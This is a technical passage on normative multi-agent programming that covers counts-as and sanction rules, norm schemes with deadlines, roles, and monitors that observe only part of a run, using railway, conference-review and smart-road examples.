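Other research on electronic institutions allowed both blocking and punishment. *Norm-Oriented Programming Language for Electronic Institutions*, by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, presents a rule language that one of AMELI's designers also worked on. The language records what an agent *attempts* to say separately from what it has *actually* said in the institution. The designer can discard or punish an attempted message that is not part of the protocol. In the paper's example, a fish auction, the price falls until someone bids. If only one buyer bids and lacks enough credit, the rules deduct a tenth of the price from that buyer's credit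 and restart the round at 120 percent of the price. The rules therefore both block the bid and punish the buyer for disrupting the sale.

Dastani and colleagues criticized S-Moise+, the software that ran organizations written in the Moise+ modelling language, for the opposite reason, that it had no built-in response to violations. They added that it typically lacked monitoring and a formal operational semantics. Hübner and Boissier, who helped to build S-Moise+, named blocking as one of its main mechanisms. Both descriptions can be right if S-Moise+ blocked some actions within the organization, such as taking a role, but did not respond when agents violated other norms.

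The Moise developers have since dealt with much of this criticism. By 2009, Boissier and Hübner had a component called the NormativeBoard, which tracked and displayed whether each agent had met its obligations. Agents then decided whether a failure deserved a sanction. Another component, the ReputationBoard, published scores for each agent, including the share of its required goals it had achieved. The designers called this an indirect sanction, and the scores can influence agents only if others consult them.

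The Normative Programming Language (NPL) followed, with a formal semantics of six rules. It has two basic constructs, `fail` for blocking and `obligation` for everything else. An example by Hübner and colleagues applies both to a single number, X:

| Value of X | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 5 | Alice must bring it below 5 within four hours |
| Above 10 | Bob must also sanction Alice within a day |
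| Above 15 | The system rejects the change |

In NPL, a sanction is a task for another agent. The designer can also choose how to treat a breach of the organization's own structure. For example, if an agent tries to join a task that already has its maximum number of agents, NPL blocks it by default, but the designer can instead let it join and oblige an agent in charge to deal with the breach.

Yan and colleagues extended NPL with explicit sanction rules in 2024 and built it into agents on JaCaMo, a current multi-agent programming platform that incorporates Moise. In their example, Alice misses a deadline and a rule produces the fact that she should be fined, unless she is in an emergency. A second norm obliges Bob to apply the fine within two seconds. If he fails, another rule produces the fact that he should be removed from the system, and the example assumes that the environment will remove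 him. The interpreter only computes these facts. According to NPL's current documentation on GitHub, an agent or the environment has to carry out the sanction.

The 2008 criticism no longer holds for detection or formal semantics, and today's tools can express sanctions directly. The remaining difference is in how sanctions are applied. A Utrecht sanction rule changes the environment as soon as a violation occurs, so it does not depend on an agent like Bob, who may be unreliable. An NPL sanction needs an agent to act on it. That agent can take circumstances into account first, but someone must make sure it does its job. Yan and colleagues argue that relying on a central authority becomes impractical in large distributed systems.

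Yan and colleagues' case study also shows a sanction that does not depend on fear of punishment. In the control system for a laboratory yoghurt plant, one agent checks whether a valve agent has put the right amount in each bottle. If its assessment of the valve agent falls below a threshold, it tells the valve agent to adjust its estimate of the flow rate. After three consecutive violations, it orders the valve to clean itself. Yan and colleagues implemented the example in JaCaMo but had not yet tested it in the real plant, and they assumed that the agents carrying out sanctions always obey.

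### Designing norms as a mechanism

The expected-fine calculation covers one passenger at a time, so it is not enough when one agent's best choice depends on what others do. Game theorists study such problems in mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants. In 2011, Bulling and Dastani applied this approach to 2OPL-style norms in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*.

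They model the environment as a set of states in which all agents act at the same time. Each combination of actions leads to a particular next state. An agent's preferences are an ordered list of conditions on the whole run of the system, each with a payoff. For a passenger who values a trip at 10, with a ticket price of 3 and a fine of 10, the list could be:

```
on the train at some point, never buys a ticket, never fined   10
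on the train at some point, never fined                         7
anything else                                                   0
```

The passenger's payoff is the number beside the first condition that the run satisfies. A *normative behaviour function*, *f*, describes what the designer wants by assigning a condition on runs to every combination of preferences the agents might have. For example, the condition could be that nobody is ever on the train without a ticket. A *norm set* consists of counts-as rules and sanction rules, and a *normative mechanism* is an environment together with a norm set.

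The main definition also needs a solution concept, which is a theory of how agents behave. Bulling and Dastani focus on Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A norm set *implements f* in Nash equilibrium if, for every combination of preferences under consideration, every equilibrium of the environment with those norms leads to a run that satisfies *f*. A norm set also meets this definition if the resulting game has no equilibrium, because there is then no equilibrium that could violate *f*. A designer should therefore check that an equilibrium exists.

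Their worked example has two agents that each show heads or tails. If the coins differ, the facts `m1` and `m2` both become true. Two tails make only `m1` true, and two heads make neither true. The designer wants `m1` and `m2` never to hold together, but under one combination of preferences both agents profit when they do. The norm set treats a state with both facts as a violation and removes `m1` as the sanction. Each cell gives the payoffs of the two agents:

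| Coins shown | Without norms | With norms |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both tails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Different | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

The norms change the equilibria from the two outcomes with different coins, which the designer wants to avoid, to the two outcomes with matching coins. The same norms also work for the second combination of preferences in the example.

The model assigns the −1 payoffs to combinations of actions that the agents can no longer perform, so the payoffs are not fines. Showing different coins should lead to a state with both `m1` and `m2`, but the sanction has replaced that state with one that contains only `m2`, which makes the combination impossible. The definitions have the same consequence for the station, although Bulling and Dastani do not discuss it. If the sanction adds `fined` to every state in which a passenger is on the train without a ticket,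 a passenger with no earlier fine cannot board without one. In this version of the model, a rule written as a punishment can therefore act as a block. The model also has no probabilities, so it cannot represent an inspector who checks one trip in four.

Bulling and Dastani prove that checking whether a given norm set implements *f* in Nash equilibrium is Π₂ᴾ-complete. This class is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with NP and that researchers believe gets harder at each level. The check is hard because it requires that, for every combination of strategies that leads to a bad run, some agent would gain by deviating. Deciding whether any suitable norm set exists is Σ₃ᴾ-complete, one level higher, because it adds a search for the norm set to that check. Applying a known norm set to the states takes polynomial time, but the size of the problem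 includes the number of states, which can double with each new fact.

The authors also point out that their norms are unrealistically powerful. A sanction can change any fact, including those the agents' preferences are about, so the designer can steer the agents in almost any direction. The authors suggest limiting which facts sanctions can change and giving each agent its own set of facts that it cares about. Sanctions then cannot influence the preferences of an agent that cares about none of the facts they can change.

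The journal article *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016) develops the approach further and adds an executable language for specifying such environments. It places the problem at the same two levels of complexity. A related paper, *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, adds the designer's costs, distinguishing a one-time cost of introducing a restriction from a cost that recurs each time the restriction applies. In the station, an automatic gate would be closer to the one-time cost, and a guard who turns away each passenger without a ticket would be closer to the recurring one.

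## Writing rules that depend on time

Suppose the railway puts a ticket machine on the train and relaxes its rule. Passengers may now board without a ticket, as long as they buy one before they get off. The designer deletes the two counts-as rules about missing tickets and gives passengers a way off the train:

```
Effects:
  { in_train }  alight  { -in_train, at_platform }
```

The new rule is hard to write as a counts-as rule. The condition `{ in_train, -ticket }` catches a passenger who is still walking to the machine. The condition `{ at_platform, -ticket }` catches a passenger who has just got off without paying, but also someone who came to the platform to meet a friend. The facts `at_platform`, `-in_train` and `-ticket` hold for both people. Only the first was on the train in an earlier state, so a rule that checks only the current state cannot tell them apart.

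A programmer can work around this by having the environment record what happened. One line in the description of `alight` would cover passengers with a ticket, and another would cover those without and add the fact `evaded`, which a counts-as rule could then treat as a violation. This works, but it moves part of the norm into the description of what actions do. A designer who later drops the norm has to edit the effects as well, and every further rule about the past needs its own recorded fact.

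### Conditions about earlier states

A more general remedy is to let counts-as rules refer to the recorded history of the environment. This needs operators from temporal logic, which deals with what held before and what will hold later. *Orwell's Nightmare for Agents?* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, 2009) presents a language for organizations that enforce norms by monitoring, regimentation and sanctions, and cites a survey of temporal logic. The rules below are illustrations that apply the textbook operators for the past to the station, not code from the chapter.

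| Operator | It holds in the latest state if |
|---|---|
| `prev(φ)` | φ held in the state just before |
| `once(φ)` | φ holds now or held in some earlier state |
| `always(φ)` | φ holds now and held in every earlier state |
| `φ since ψ` | ψ held in some state, and φ has held in every state after that one, up to now |

The organization starts with a history of one state and adds a state after each action it accepts. It evaluates every condition at the last state in this history. In the first state, `prev(φ)` is false for any φ because there is no earlier state. A condition without temporal operators depends only on the last state, so the old counts-as rules keep their meaning.

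Operators about the past suit a monitor because the list is always finite, so each condition is either true or false when the monitor checks it. A condition about the future, such as "she will buy a ticket eventually", has no settled value while the system is still running.

The rule about buying a ticket during the ride becomes:

```
{ -in_train, prev(in_train, -ticket) }  =>  { viol_ride }
```

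The comma inside `prev` means "and". The rule applies to someone who is off the train now and was aboard without a ticket one state ago. It never applies to the friend on the platform, who was not on the train, or to a passenger who used the machine on board. The violation lasts for only one state, because once anyone acts again, the passenger is off the train in both the current and the previous state. An interpreter that charges a credit card whenever this rule applies would therefore charge once per ride.

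Keeping the complete history would take more and more memory, but these operators do not require it. Their current value depends only on the current facts and on their own value one state earlier:

```
once(φ) now       =  φ now,  or  once(φ) one state ago
(φ since ψ) now   =  ψ now,  or  (φ now  and  (φ since ψ) one state ago)
```

The organization can store one truth value for each operator in the program, or one for each passenger if the rules contain variables.

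### A second ride without a ticket

Now suppose that the railway fines the first ride without a ticket but wants to make a second one impossible. The obvious rule blocks anyone who is aboard without a ticket and has been aboard without a ticket before:

```
{ in_train, -ticket, prev(once(in_train, -ticket)) }  =>  { viol⊥ }
```

This rule is wrong, and three states are enough to show it.

| State | Action | Passenger's facts | Aboard without a ticket before? | Result |
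|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (start) | `at_platform, -in_train, -ticket` | no | |
| 1 | the passenger embarks | `-at_platform, in_train, -ticket` | no | accepted |
| 2 | a clerk opens a ticket window | `-at_platform, in_train, -ticket` | yes, in state 1 | `viol⊥`, refused |

The passenger is still on her first ride and has only stayed in her seat while someone else acted, but under the rule, state 1 counts as an earlier offence. As with the unpaid fine that locked the platform, the organization blocks every other agent's action until she buys a ticket or gets off. She can still do either, because each makes part of the condition false.

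The rule needs to recognize that a ride has ended. A passenger has completed a ride without paying if, at some point, she was off the train directly after being aboard without a ticket:

```
{ in_train, -ticket,
  once(-in_train, prev(in_train, -ticket)) }  =>  { viol⊥ }
```

In state 2 the last condition is now false, because she has never left the train, and the clerk can open the window. If she gets off without paying and tries to board again without a ticket, the condition is true and the organization blocks `embark`. From then on she has to buy her ticket on the platform, because she can't board without one to use the machine on the train.

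For any history rule that ends in `viol⊥`, it is worth checking whether the condition can become true while the offender does nothing. If it can, the organization will block whichever agent acts next.

### Norms with a deadline

A history rule is applied to a passenger after the fact, so while she is on the train, nothing in the program states what she must do or by when. *Programming Normative Artifacts with Declarative Obligations and Prohibitions* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) covers norms that state this directly, as conditional obligations and prohibitions with deadlines. The programmer writes a norm scheme, and when its condition becomes true for a particular agent, the organization creates a norm instance, which is that agent's concrete duty.

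A declarative norm describes a state to reach or avoid, without prescribing an action. Testerink gives the example of drivers approaching a traffic jam. A norm could order them to brake or require them to have a low speed. 2OPL uses the second kind, which lets drivers choose how to slow down. Such a norm also doesn't specify who must bring about the state, so an obligation that a ticket exists for a passenger is met even if her friend buys it.

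Dybalova and colleagues give the 2OPL syntax for such norms. The ticket rule for the train looks like this:

```
norm( ride_ticket(X),                      % label
      ( in_train(X) ),                     % condition
      obligation( X,                       % who is obliged
                  [ticket(X)],             % state to bring about
                  at_platform(X),          % deadline
                  [fined(X,25)] ) ).       % sanction
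```

A passenger who boards without a ticket acquires an obligation to buy one before she steps onto the platform. If she misses this deadline, the organization adds the fine. The friend on the platform never boards, so the organization never creates an instance of the obligation for him.

A prohibition has the same six parts, except that it uses `prohibition` instead of `obligation` and specifies a state to avoid. Every variable must have a value when the organization creates the instance. The sanction is a list of facts, and the published grammar has no symbol for removing a fact.

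Testerink's notation for his own language names each part and adds two. An "expiration" condition ends an instance without any consequence, and an "obeyed" entry lists facts to add or remove when the agent complies, such as a reward. If the programmer leaves out a part, the interpreter fills in a default value for most of them. The default deadline is `false`, a condition that never becomes true. A prohibition without a deadline therefore lasts indefinitely, but an obligation without one can never be violated, because the organization detects a broken obligation only when its deadline arrives.

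### The interpreter's loop

Dybalova and colleagues describe the interpreter as a loop that observes actions, applies their effects and then processes the norms. Testerink's Prolog code fills in the details:

```
repeat forever:
  take the next action and update the facts
  repeat until the facts stop changing:
    for every scheme whose condition holds:
      create an instance, unless the same one already exists
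    for every instance:
      if its expiration holds:                       remove it
      else if its obliged state holds:               apply "obeyed", remove it
      else if its prohibited state holds:            apply "violated", remove it
      else if its deadline holds and it is
           an obligation:                            apply "violated", remove it
           a prohibition:                            apply "obeyed", remove it
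```

The inner repetition is necessary because a sanction can change the facts, and the new facts can meet the condition of another norm. But it could also run forever if a scheme's condition and expiration hold at the same time, because each round creates an instance and removes it again. Testerink stores instances as facts, so a simple test would find changed facts in every round. His Prolog engine avoids the endless loop by ignoring changes to the instances.

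According to Testerink, only a prototype in Jess, a rule engine for Java, could run these norms before his thesis of June 2012. A 2OPL interpreter from 2010 lacked them and, he writes, did not work properly. He added them to 2OPL by translating each one into the format of his own language. When a norm labelled `a` is violated, its translation produces the fact `viol(a)`, and a separate sanction rule responds to that fact.

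### A review that is due and a paper that is too long

The Utrecht group also used a conference management system as an example. Reviewers must upload their reviews before the chair starts collecting them, and a submitted paper may have at most 15 pages. With names chosen for illustration, the norms in 2OPL could be:

```
longer_than(P,L) :- pages(P,N), N > L.

norm( review_due(R,P),
      ( phase(review), assigned(R,P) ),
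      obligation( R, [review(R,P)], phase(collect), [late(R,P)] ) ).

norm( page_limit(A,P),
      ( phase(submission), author(A,P) ),
      prohibition( A, [longer_than(P,15)], phase(review), [rejected(P)] ) ).
```

The first line is a Prolog rule that looks up the paper's length whenever the interpreter queries it. The page limit requires this rule because the number of pages, `N`, has no value yet when an author registers a paper and the prohibition comes into force. The instance can therefore contain only the paper and the limit.

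Take two reviewers of paper `p7`, Rita and Sam. The table follows their obligations through Testerink's version of the loop.

| Event | Rita's obligation | Sam's obligation |
|---|---|---|
| The chair opens the review phase | created | created |
| Rita uploads her review | fulfilled and removed | open |
| The chair opens the collection phase | none | violated: `late(sam,p7)` added, instance removed |
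| Sam uploads his review | none | none, and `late(sam,p7)` remains |

Rita's obligation to upload her review ends for good only when the review phase ends. After her upload, the phase is still running and she is still assigned to the paper, so the condition of the scheme still holds. At every later action in that phase, the interpreter creates the obligation again and removes it at once because the review is there. If Rita withdraws the review before the deadline, the next instance stays open and she has to upload it again.

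When the chair opens the collection phase, that action must delete `phase(review)` as well as add `phase(collect)`. If the programmer forgets the deletion, the condition and the deadline both hold from then on. After every action in the system, the interpreter then creates Sam's obligation and finds it violated. Adding `late(sam,p7)` again changes nothing, but if the sanction sent Sam an email, he would get one each time.

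The page limit is a prohibition that comes into force when Anna registers paper `p8` in the submission phase. If she uploads 18 pages, she violates it at that step, and the organization adds `rejected(p8)` without waiting for the deadline. Cutting the paper to 14 pages an hour later does not undo the rejection. If her first upload is 14 pages, the prohibition stays in force until the review phase opens, when the interpreter closes it as obeyed. A 16-page final version uploaded after that breaks no rule.

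After a violation, the interpreter removes Anna's prohibition and then recreates it, because the submission phase continues and she is still the author. The paper is still too long, so she is in violation again after every action by any author. In Testerink's notation, the programmer can prevent these repeated violations by adding `not rejected(P)` to the condition.

A chair who wants to tolerate long drafts should write the page limit as an obligation whose state is "at most 15 pages" and whose deadline is the start of the review phase. Anna could then upload 18 pages and shorten the paper to 15 by then without penalty, because only the last version before the deadline matters.

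### A prohibition that applies too early

Testerink's main example shows how easily the choice between the two forms goes wrong. On his smart road, signs with sensors show the current speed limit, and a car that passes one sign should have adapted its speed by the next. Without the parts that deal with several organizations, the norm is:

```
norm {
  name: speed_limit.
  precondition: passed_sensor(Car,Sensor), speed_limit(Sensor,Limit),
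                next(Sensor,Next).
  prohibition:  exceeds_limit(Car,Limit).
  deadline:     passed_sensor(Car,Next).
  violated:     +fine(Car,Sensor,100).
}
```

In the thesis's own data, a car passes sensor 1 at 114 kilometres an hour, where the limit is 120, and the sign at sensor 2 shows 80. According to a hand trace of the code, if the car reaches sensor 2 at the same speed, the interpreter creates a prohibition on exceeding 80, compares the recorded speed of 114 with it in the same round, and fines the driver at the first sign that shows the lower limit. The norm works as described only where the next sensor is in another road segment, because that segment's organization does not have the car's speed until the car arrives.

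Turning the prohibition into an obligation to drive at 80 or less does not repair it. A car that passes sensor 2 at 70 would fulfil the obligation immediately and could then pass sensor 3 at 110 without breaking it. The prohibited state itself has to include the place where the speed matters:

```
  prohibition:  passed_sensor(Car,Next), exceeds_limit(Car,Limit).
```

The prohibition still exists from sensor 2 onward, but the car can violate it only at sensor 3, with the speed it has there.

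### How often to check

The loop above processes all norms after every action, which Testerink calls a totalitarian strategy. He also describes a liberal strategy, which allows several actions between checks, for example by checking every 100 milliseconds. He argues that constantly checking everything on a busy road wastes computing time, and that a car cannot change lanes fast enough to escape a check every 30 milliseconds.

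If the interpreter checks norms less often, it can miss a violation of a prohibition that begins and ends between two checks, such as an 18-page upload that the author replaces with 14 pages a moment later. It can also accept late work under an obligation. If Sam uploads his review after the chair opens the collection phase but before the next check, the interpreter finds that the review is in and the deadline has passed. It tests for the review first, so Sam counts as on time. In 2OPL, `viol⊥` depends on a check after every action, because the organization has to undo the offending action before anything else happens.

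### Norms for when a norm has been broken

Sam's missing review creates a new duty, because somebody has to deal with it. Logicians call a duty that arises from breaking another one a contrary-to-duty obligation, and formal systems of obligation have long had trouble representing such duties consistently. 2OPL avoids the difficulty by using the words "obligation" and "prohibition" without the logic behind them. Testerink defends this choice on the practical grounds that models of the full logic are hard to program and hardly anyone needs to express an obligation to be obliged.

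In his language, a violation adds an ordinary fact, and another norm can have that fact as its condition. The 2OPL norm for reviews already adds `late(R,P)`, so a second norm can make the chair find a replacement:

```
norm( replace_reviewer(R,P),
      ( phase(collect), late(R,P), chair(C) ),
      obligation( C, [reassigned(P)], phase(decision), [delayed(P)] ) ).
```

When the chair opens the collection phase, the first round of the inner loop detects Sam's violation and adds `late(sam,p7)`. The next round detects that the second norm's condition is true and creates the chair's obligation. Both rounds occur during the processing of one action. The chair then has until the decision phase to fulfil the obligation. A third norm could refer to `delayed(P)`, and the designer could add as many further steps as they want.

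The condition includes `phase(collect)` so that the norm doesn't fire after the collect phase. The program never deletes `late(sam,p7)`, so without `phase(collect)` the interpreter would keep creating the chair's obligation during the decision phase, when the obligation's deadline has already arrived.

A norm scheme leaves a lasting record of each violation if its sanction specifies a suitable fact. This makes it more convenient than a counts-as rule for procedures that escalate in several stages.

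### Which form to use

Testerink's interpreter also runs the older rules, and his translation shows how the forms relate. It turns a counts-as rule into a prohibition whose condition is always true and which has no deadline. Whenever the facts of the moment settle whether something is wrong, the counts-as rule is the better choice, because it is shorter and creates no instances to keep track of. The page limit is a case of this kind:

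```
{ phase(submission), longer_than(P,15) }  =>  { viol_pages(P) }
```

Dennis and colleagues check the page limit after a paper is uploaded, and the sanction rejects an overlong paper by deleting it from the database. The one advantage of writing the limit as a prohibition instead is that the author can learn of it before uploading. In the framework of Dybalova and colleagues, the organization writes each new instance into a shared data store, which notifies the agent concerned.

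A rule over the history suits offences that depend on the order of events, such as a passenger boarding again after an unpaid ride. It can also lead to `viol⊥`, so that the organization blocks an action because of what the agent did earlier. A norm scheme suits anything an agent has to do by a certain time.

Obligations of this sort are hard to enforce by blocking, because the violation is something that did not happen. A designer could try it with the reviews:

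```
{ phase(collect), assigned(R,P), -review(R,P) }  =>  { viol⊥ }
```

The organization would then refuse to let the chair open the collection phase while any review is missing. No reviewer could miss the deadline, but one idle reviewer could hold up the whole conference. If the deadline is a clock time, the organization has no action to refuse and can only impose a sanction.

Norms for N-2APL agents must take a narrower form. These agents schedule their plans around the obligations they receive, and Dybalova and colleagues restrict the norms to keep that reasoning fast. Deadlines must be times counted from the moment the organization creates the norm instance, so "before the collection phase" becomes a number of milliseconds. Each sanction must be a single fact. Prohibitions cannot have deadlines, so the prohibited state itself must specify the phase in which the page limit applies. For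 instance, a Prolog rule can make `long_submission(P)` true only while submissions are open.

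## Roles and monitoring: how agents enter and what the organization sees

The review norms in the previous section apply to any agent recorded in the facts as assigned to a paper, but they don't cover how agents get assigned. A conference needs some control over this, if only because nobody should review their own paper. Human organizations use roles such as author, reviewer and chair to do this, and the Utrecht group added roles to its languages too.

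### A role as a label

The simplest approach treats a role as one more fact, which an agent acquires through an external action and which rules can mention. With names chosen for illustration:

```
Effects:
  { not plays(X,author,P) }    register(X,P)  { plays(X,author,P) }
  { not plays(X,reviewer,P) }  accept(X,P)    { plays(X,reviewer,P) }

Counts-as rules:
  { plays(X,author,P), plays(X,reviewer,P) }  =>  { viol⊥ }
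```

Once Anna has registered paper `p8`, the organization refuses her `accept(anna,p8)`, because she would then be both author and reviewer of the same paper. She can still review `p7`. If the programmer left out the variable `P`, the rule would bar every author from reviewing any paper, and most conferences would have too few reviewers. The organization also refuses Sam's registration as a co-author of `p8` if he is already reviewing it.

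A role label is easy to add, but it doesn't help the agent do the job. An agent labeled as a reviewer, for example, must already have everything a reviewer does in its own program.

### A role as a program

Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer presented a fuller design at the AAMAS 2009 conference on autonomous agents. In it, a role is a small program with its own beliefs, goals and plans, and with conditions for entering and leaving the role. Each agent that takes the role gets its own position, a running instance of the program inside the organization.

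Their example has an agent called john who takes the role of reviewer. The sketch below shows the parts of such a role. Its notation and conditions are illustrative, not the published code:

```
Role reviewer:
  Enter if:  phase(review), not author(Player,p7)
  Beliefs:   assigned(p7)
  Goals:     reviewed(p7)
  Plans:     reviewed(P) <- assigned(P) | { read(P); upload_review(P) }
  Leave if:  reviewed(p7)
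```

When john asks to become a reviewer, the organization tests the entry condition. If it holds, the organization creates a position with the role's beliefs, goals and plans. John's own program stays unchanged outside the organization, which cannot inspect it. If mary also becomes a reviewer, she gets her own position, so the records about her paper stay separate from those about john's. John can give up the role only when the leaving condition holds, which in this sketch means after he has submitted the review.

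Only positions may change the brute facts. John's own program cannot upload a file or alter a record directly, so an agent without a position cannot affect the conference. The designer also has to take less on trust because, although nobody can read john's code, the code that acts on the environment belongs to the organization, and every change comes from a known role with a known player.

Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer wanted monitoring as a separate part of the organization, even though a designer who writes the plans of every role could leave out the forbidden ones. The reviewer example suggests why. A plan for uploading a review does not ensure that john delivers one on time. If he is also an author, each position may be acceptable on its own while the two together create a conflict of interest, which neither role program covers. And when the chair lowers the page limit, changing one norm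 is easier than changing the plans of every role that handles papers.

Other systems handle entry differently. Testerink explains that in S-Moise+, an agent called the OrgManager decides whether another agent may take the role it requests. He also describes a system by Piunti and colleagues in which an event in the environment can give an agent a role, so that a car becomes a driver by entering the road. This suits a highway better than an entry procedure, since cars enter a road without requesting a role. Testerink left roles out of his own language for smart roads.

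### When the organization misses an action

The early Utrecht languages assume that the organization observes every external action and that its own rules determine the action's effect. Positions fit this assumption, but neither part of it holds on a highway. Testerink points out that a car turns its wheels rather than calling an action in the environment. A sensor registers the result, and the organization proceeds as if the car had called an action.

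Suppose the railway station opens a side door that has no sensor, and a conductor starts selling tickets without reporting the sales. The results below come from applying the station program's rules to a separate set of facts for each passenger.

| What happens | What the facts record | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger without a ticket walks in by the side door | not on the platform | no fine |
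| The same passenger boards the train | not on the platform, not in the train | the precondition of `embark` fails, so the organization does not record the ride or apply the train rule |
| Another passenger buys from the conductor and enters by the main door | no ticket | a fine for someone who has paid |
| A fined passenger leaves by the side door | still on the platform | the violation continues |

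The second row is the most troublesome case. The organization received the attempt to board but evaluated it against outdated facts. A single missed action can therefore make the organization misjudge later actions that it observes correctly.

### Monitors that see part of a run

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, drop the assumption of perfect observation and define what a limited monitor can establish. They describe a system by its runs, where a run is an infinite sequence of states that the system can go through:

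```
R               all possible runs of the system
N ⊆ R           a norm: the runs that comply with it
m : R → P(R)    a monitor: m(r) is the set of runs that might
                have occurred, as far as it can tell, when r occurs
```

P(R) is the collection of all sets of runs. If every run in `m(r)` breaks the norm, the monitor detects a violation. If every run in `m(r)` complies, it detects compliance. If `m(r)` contains runs of both kinds, the result is "indifference", meaning that the observations do not determine whether the norm was broken.

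An *ideal* monitor always narrows the possibilities down to the actual run. A *correct* monitor may leave other runs open but never excludes the actual one, so a noisy camera that reports a car where there was none is not correct. For a given norm, a monitor is *sound* if every violation it detects is real, *complete* if it detects every real violation, and *sufficient* if it is both. A correct monitor is always sound, though it can miss violations. It detects a violation only when every run in `m(r)`, the set of runs it leaves open, breaks the norm, and the actual run is in that set.

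The example is a road that narrows to a single lane, with one car approaching from the left and one from the right. If both are waiting, the car from the right goes first, and the cars must never be in the bottleneck together. Each car can wait or move forward, but not reverse.

If the only monitor checks whether the left car gets through before the right car, monitoring is sound but not complete. If the left car gets through first, it must have broken the rule, since it may enter only when the right car is leaving or has already left. But if both cars enter together and leave together, neither gets through first, and the monitor does not detect the violation.

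Bulling and colleagues then combine three detectors, each of which gives one yes-or-no answer about a whole run. All three answer yes if the left car never enters. Otherwise, each answers yes in only one situation. The "waiting" detector does so if the right car stays in front of the bottleneck while the left car enters, the "inside" detector if the right car is in the bottleneck and stays there, and the "together" detector if the right car enters in the same step. Working through the definitions gives five kinds of run:

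| The left car | Waiting | Inside | Together | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never enters | yes | yes | yes | kept |
| enters while the right car waits | yes | no | no | broken |
| enters while the right car is inside | no | yes | no | broken |
| enters at the same moment as the right car | no | no | yes | broken |
| enters as the right car leaves, or later | no | no | no | kept |

No detector is sufficient alone. For instance, the "waiting" detector gives the same result whether the left car pushes in ahead of the right car or never moves. The combined monitor is sufficient because each kind of run produces a different combination of results.

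A designer can test other sets of detectors in the same way, by listing the kinds of run and looking for two that produce the same answers although one keeps the norm and the other breaks it. The detectors suffice exactly when no such pair exists. With *n* yes-or-no detectors there are at most 2ⁿ patterns of answers. A single detector therefore has to give one answer for every run that keeps the norm and the other answer for every run that breaks it, unless all runs keep the norm or all runs break it.

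Real systems have too many runs to list in a table. Bulling and colleagues prove that checking whether a given set of detectors suffices is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether some selection from the set would. Such problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but known methods can take exponential time to solve them. The result covers detectors and norms written in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for properties of runs. Verifying an ordinary property of a system in that logic is also PSPACE-complete. The model omits the price of detectors, which Bulling and colleagues left for later work.

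If better sensors are too expensive or impossible to install, the designer can change the norm instead. *Norm approximation for imperfect monitors* gives an algorithm that takes a monitor and a norm and constructs a substitute norm that the monitor can check without error. No other such substitute would miss fewer violations of the original norm. If the monitor establishes only who gets through first, the substitute would be that the left car must not get through before the right one. The road authority could enforce this rule every time. But a left car would still comply if it entered the bottleneck while the right car was there and got out no earlier, which is one of the dangerous cases the original norm was meant to prevent.

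### Monitoring what agents say

The station and road examples concern physical acts, but in a marketplace agents also act by making statements. *A Programming Approach to Monitoring Communication in an Organisational Environment* (Dastani, van der Torre and Yorke-Smith, 2012) outlines how 2OPL could cover such statements. Certain messages would count as commitments, and the organization would track whether agents keep them.

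A commitment has six parts, written C(x, y, p, q, d₁, d₂). Agent *x* commits to agent *y* that if *p* comes about by deadline d₁, *x* will bring about *q* by deadline d₂. Suppose a buyer offers a seller 20 euros for a book, payable by day 5 if the seller sends it by day 2. In simplified notation, the rules are:

```
{ offer(X,Y,P,Q,D1,D2) }     =>  { conditional(X,Y,P,Q,D1,D2) }   % counts-as rule
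{ violated(X,Y,P,Q,D1,D2) }  =>  { blacklist(X) }                 % sanction rule
```

The offer immediately creates a conditional commitment. If the seller doesn't send the book in time, the buyer owes nothing. If the book goes out on day 2 and the buyer has not paid by day 5, the buyer goes on a blacklist. In the published rule, the conditional commitment triggers the sanction, so taken literally the rule would blacklist the buyer for making the offer. The accompanying text ties the sanction to the missed payment, and the version above follows the text.

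Agents can also cancel a commitment, release the other party from one, report that something cannot happen, or tell another agent that something is true. A separate action, `do`, changes the environment. The organization needs information about both messages and changes to the environment, because it can detect the broken promise only by comparing a message with a payment that never arrived.

The design assumes that agents say what they believe and that their messages reach the organization. An offer made over a private channel creates no commitment that the organization could track. Some systems prevent private channels. Testerink describes one by Gaertner and colleagues in which agents cannot communicate directly and each has a "governor", a program that can block its messages. He considers this a poor fit for a highway, where direct transmission between vehicles is useful. The 2012 paper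 is only a short outline, and Dastani and colleagues had yet to apply the approach to realistic scenarios.

### Several organizations on one road

A single organization for a national road network would have to collect the measurements of thousands of cars in one place and process them. Local roads also belong to local authorities, who want to set their own rules. For these reasons, Testerink divides the environment among several organizations, which he calls suborganizations, with one for each segment of his smart road.

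Others had divided the work before Testerink, but each of their norms applied to only one part of the environment. He cites an example from Okuyama and colleagues of a factory where people may work longer without a break in quiet rooms than in noisy ones. Separate rules for each room cannot cover a worker who spends the morning in a quiet room and the afternoon in a noisy one.

His solution is the label. A program consists of facts, `update` blocks for the effects of actions and `norm` blocks, in any order. A fact without a label belongs to the organization itself. With a label, `$b:p` reads the fact `p` from organization `b`, while `$b:+p` and `$b:-p` add it there or remove it. The speed norm from the previous section needs only a few changes to work across segments:

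```
  prohibition:  $Segment:exceeds_limit(Car,Limit).
  deadline:     $Segment:passed_sensor(Car,Next).
  expiration:   $Segment:broken(sensors).
  violated:     $fineDB:+fine(Car,Sensor,100).
  obeyed:       $fineDB:+obey_point(Car,Sensor).
```

`Segment` is the segment that contains the next sensor, and `fineDB` is a separate organization that stores fines. If a car passes sensor 3, the last in segment `a`, while the sign there shows 80, segment `a` creates a prohibition on exceeding 80 that refers to facts in segment `b`. When the car reaches sensor 1 of `b`, segment `a` queries `b` for the car's speed there and sends `fineDB` either a fine or a point for good conduct.

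The interpreter reads a fact from another organization by sending that organization a query. When a norm's precondition still has open variables, the reply lists every matching fact, and for the other parts of the norm it is just true or false. The interpreter writes a fact by broadcasting the whole list of changes to every organization, and each picks out the changes that carry its own label.

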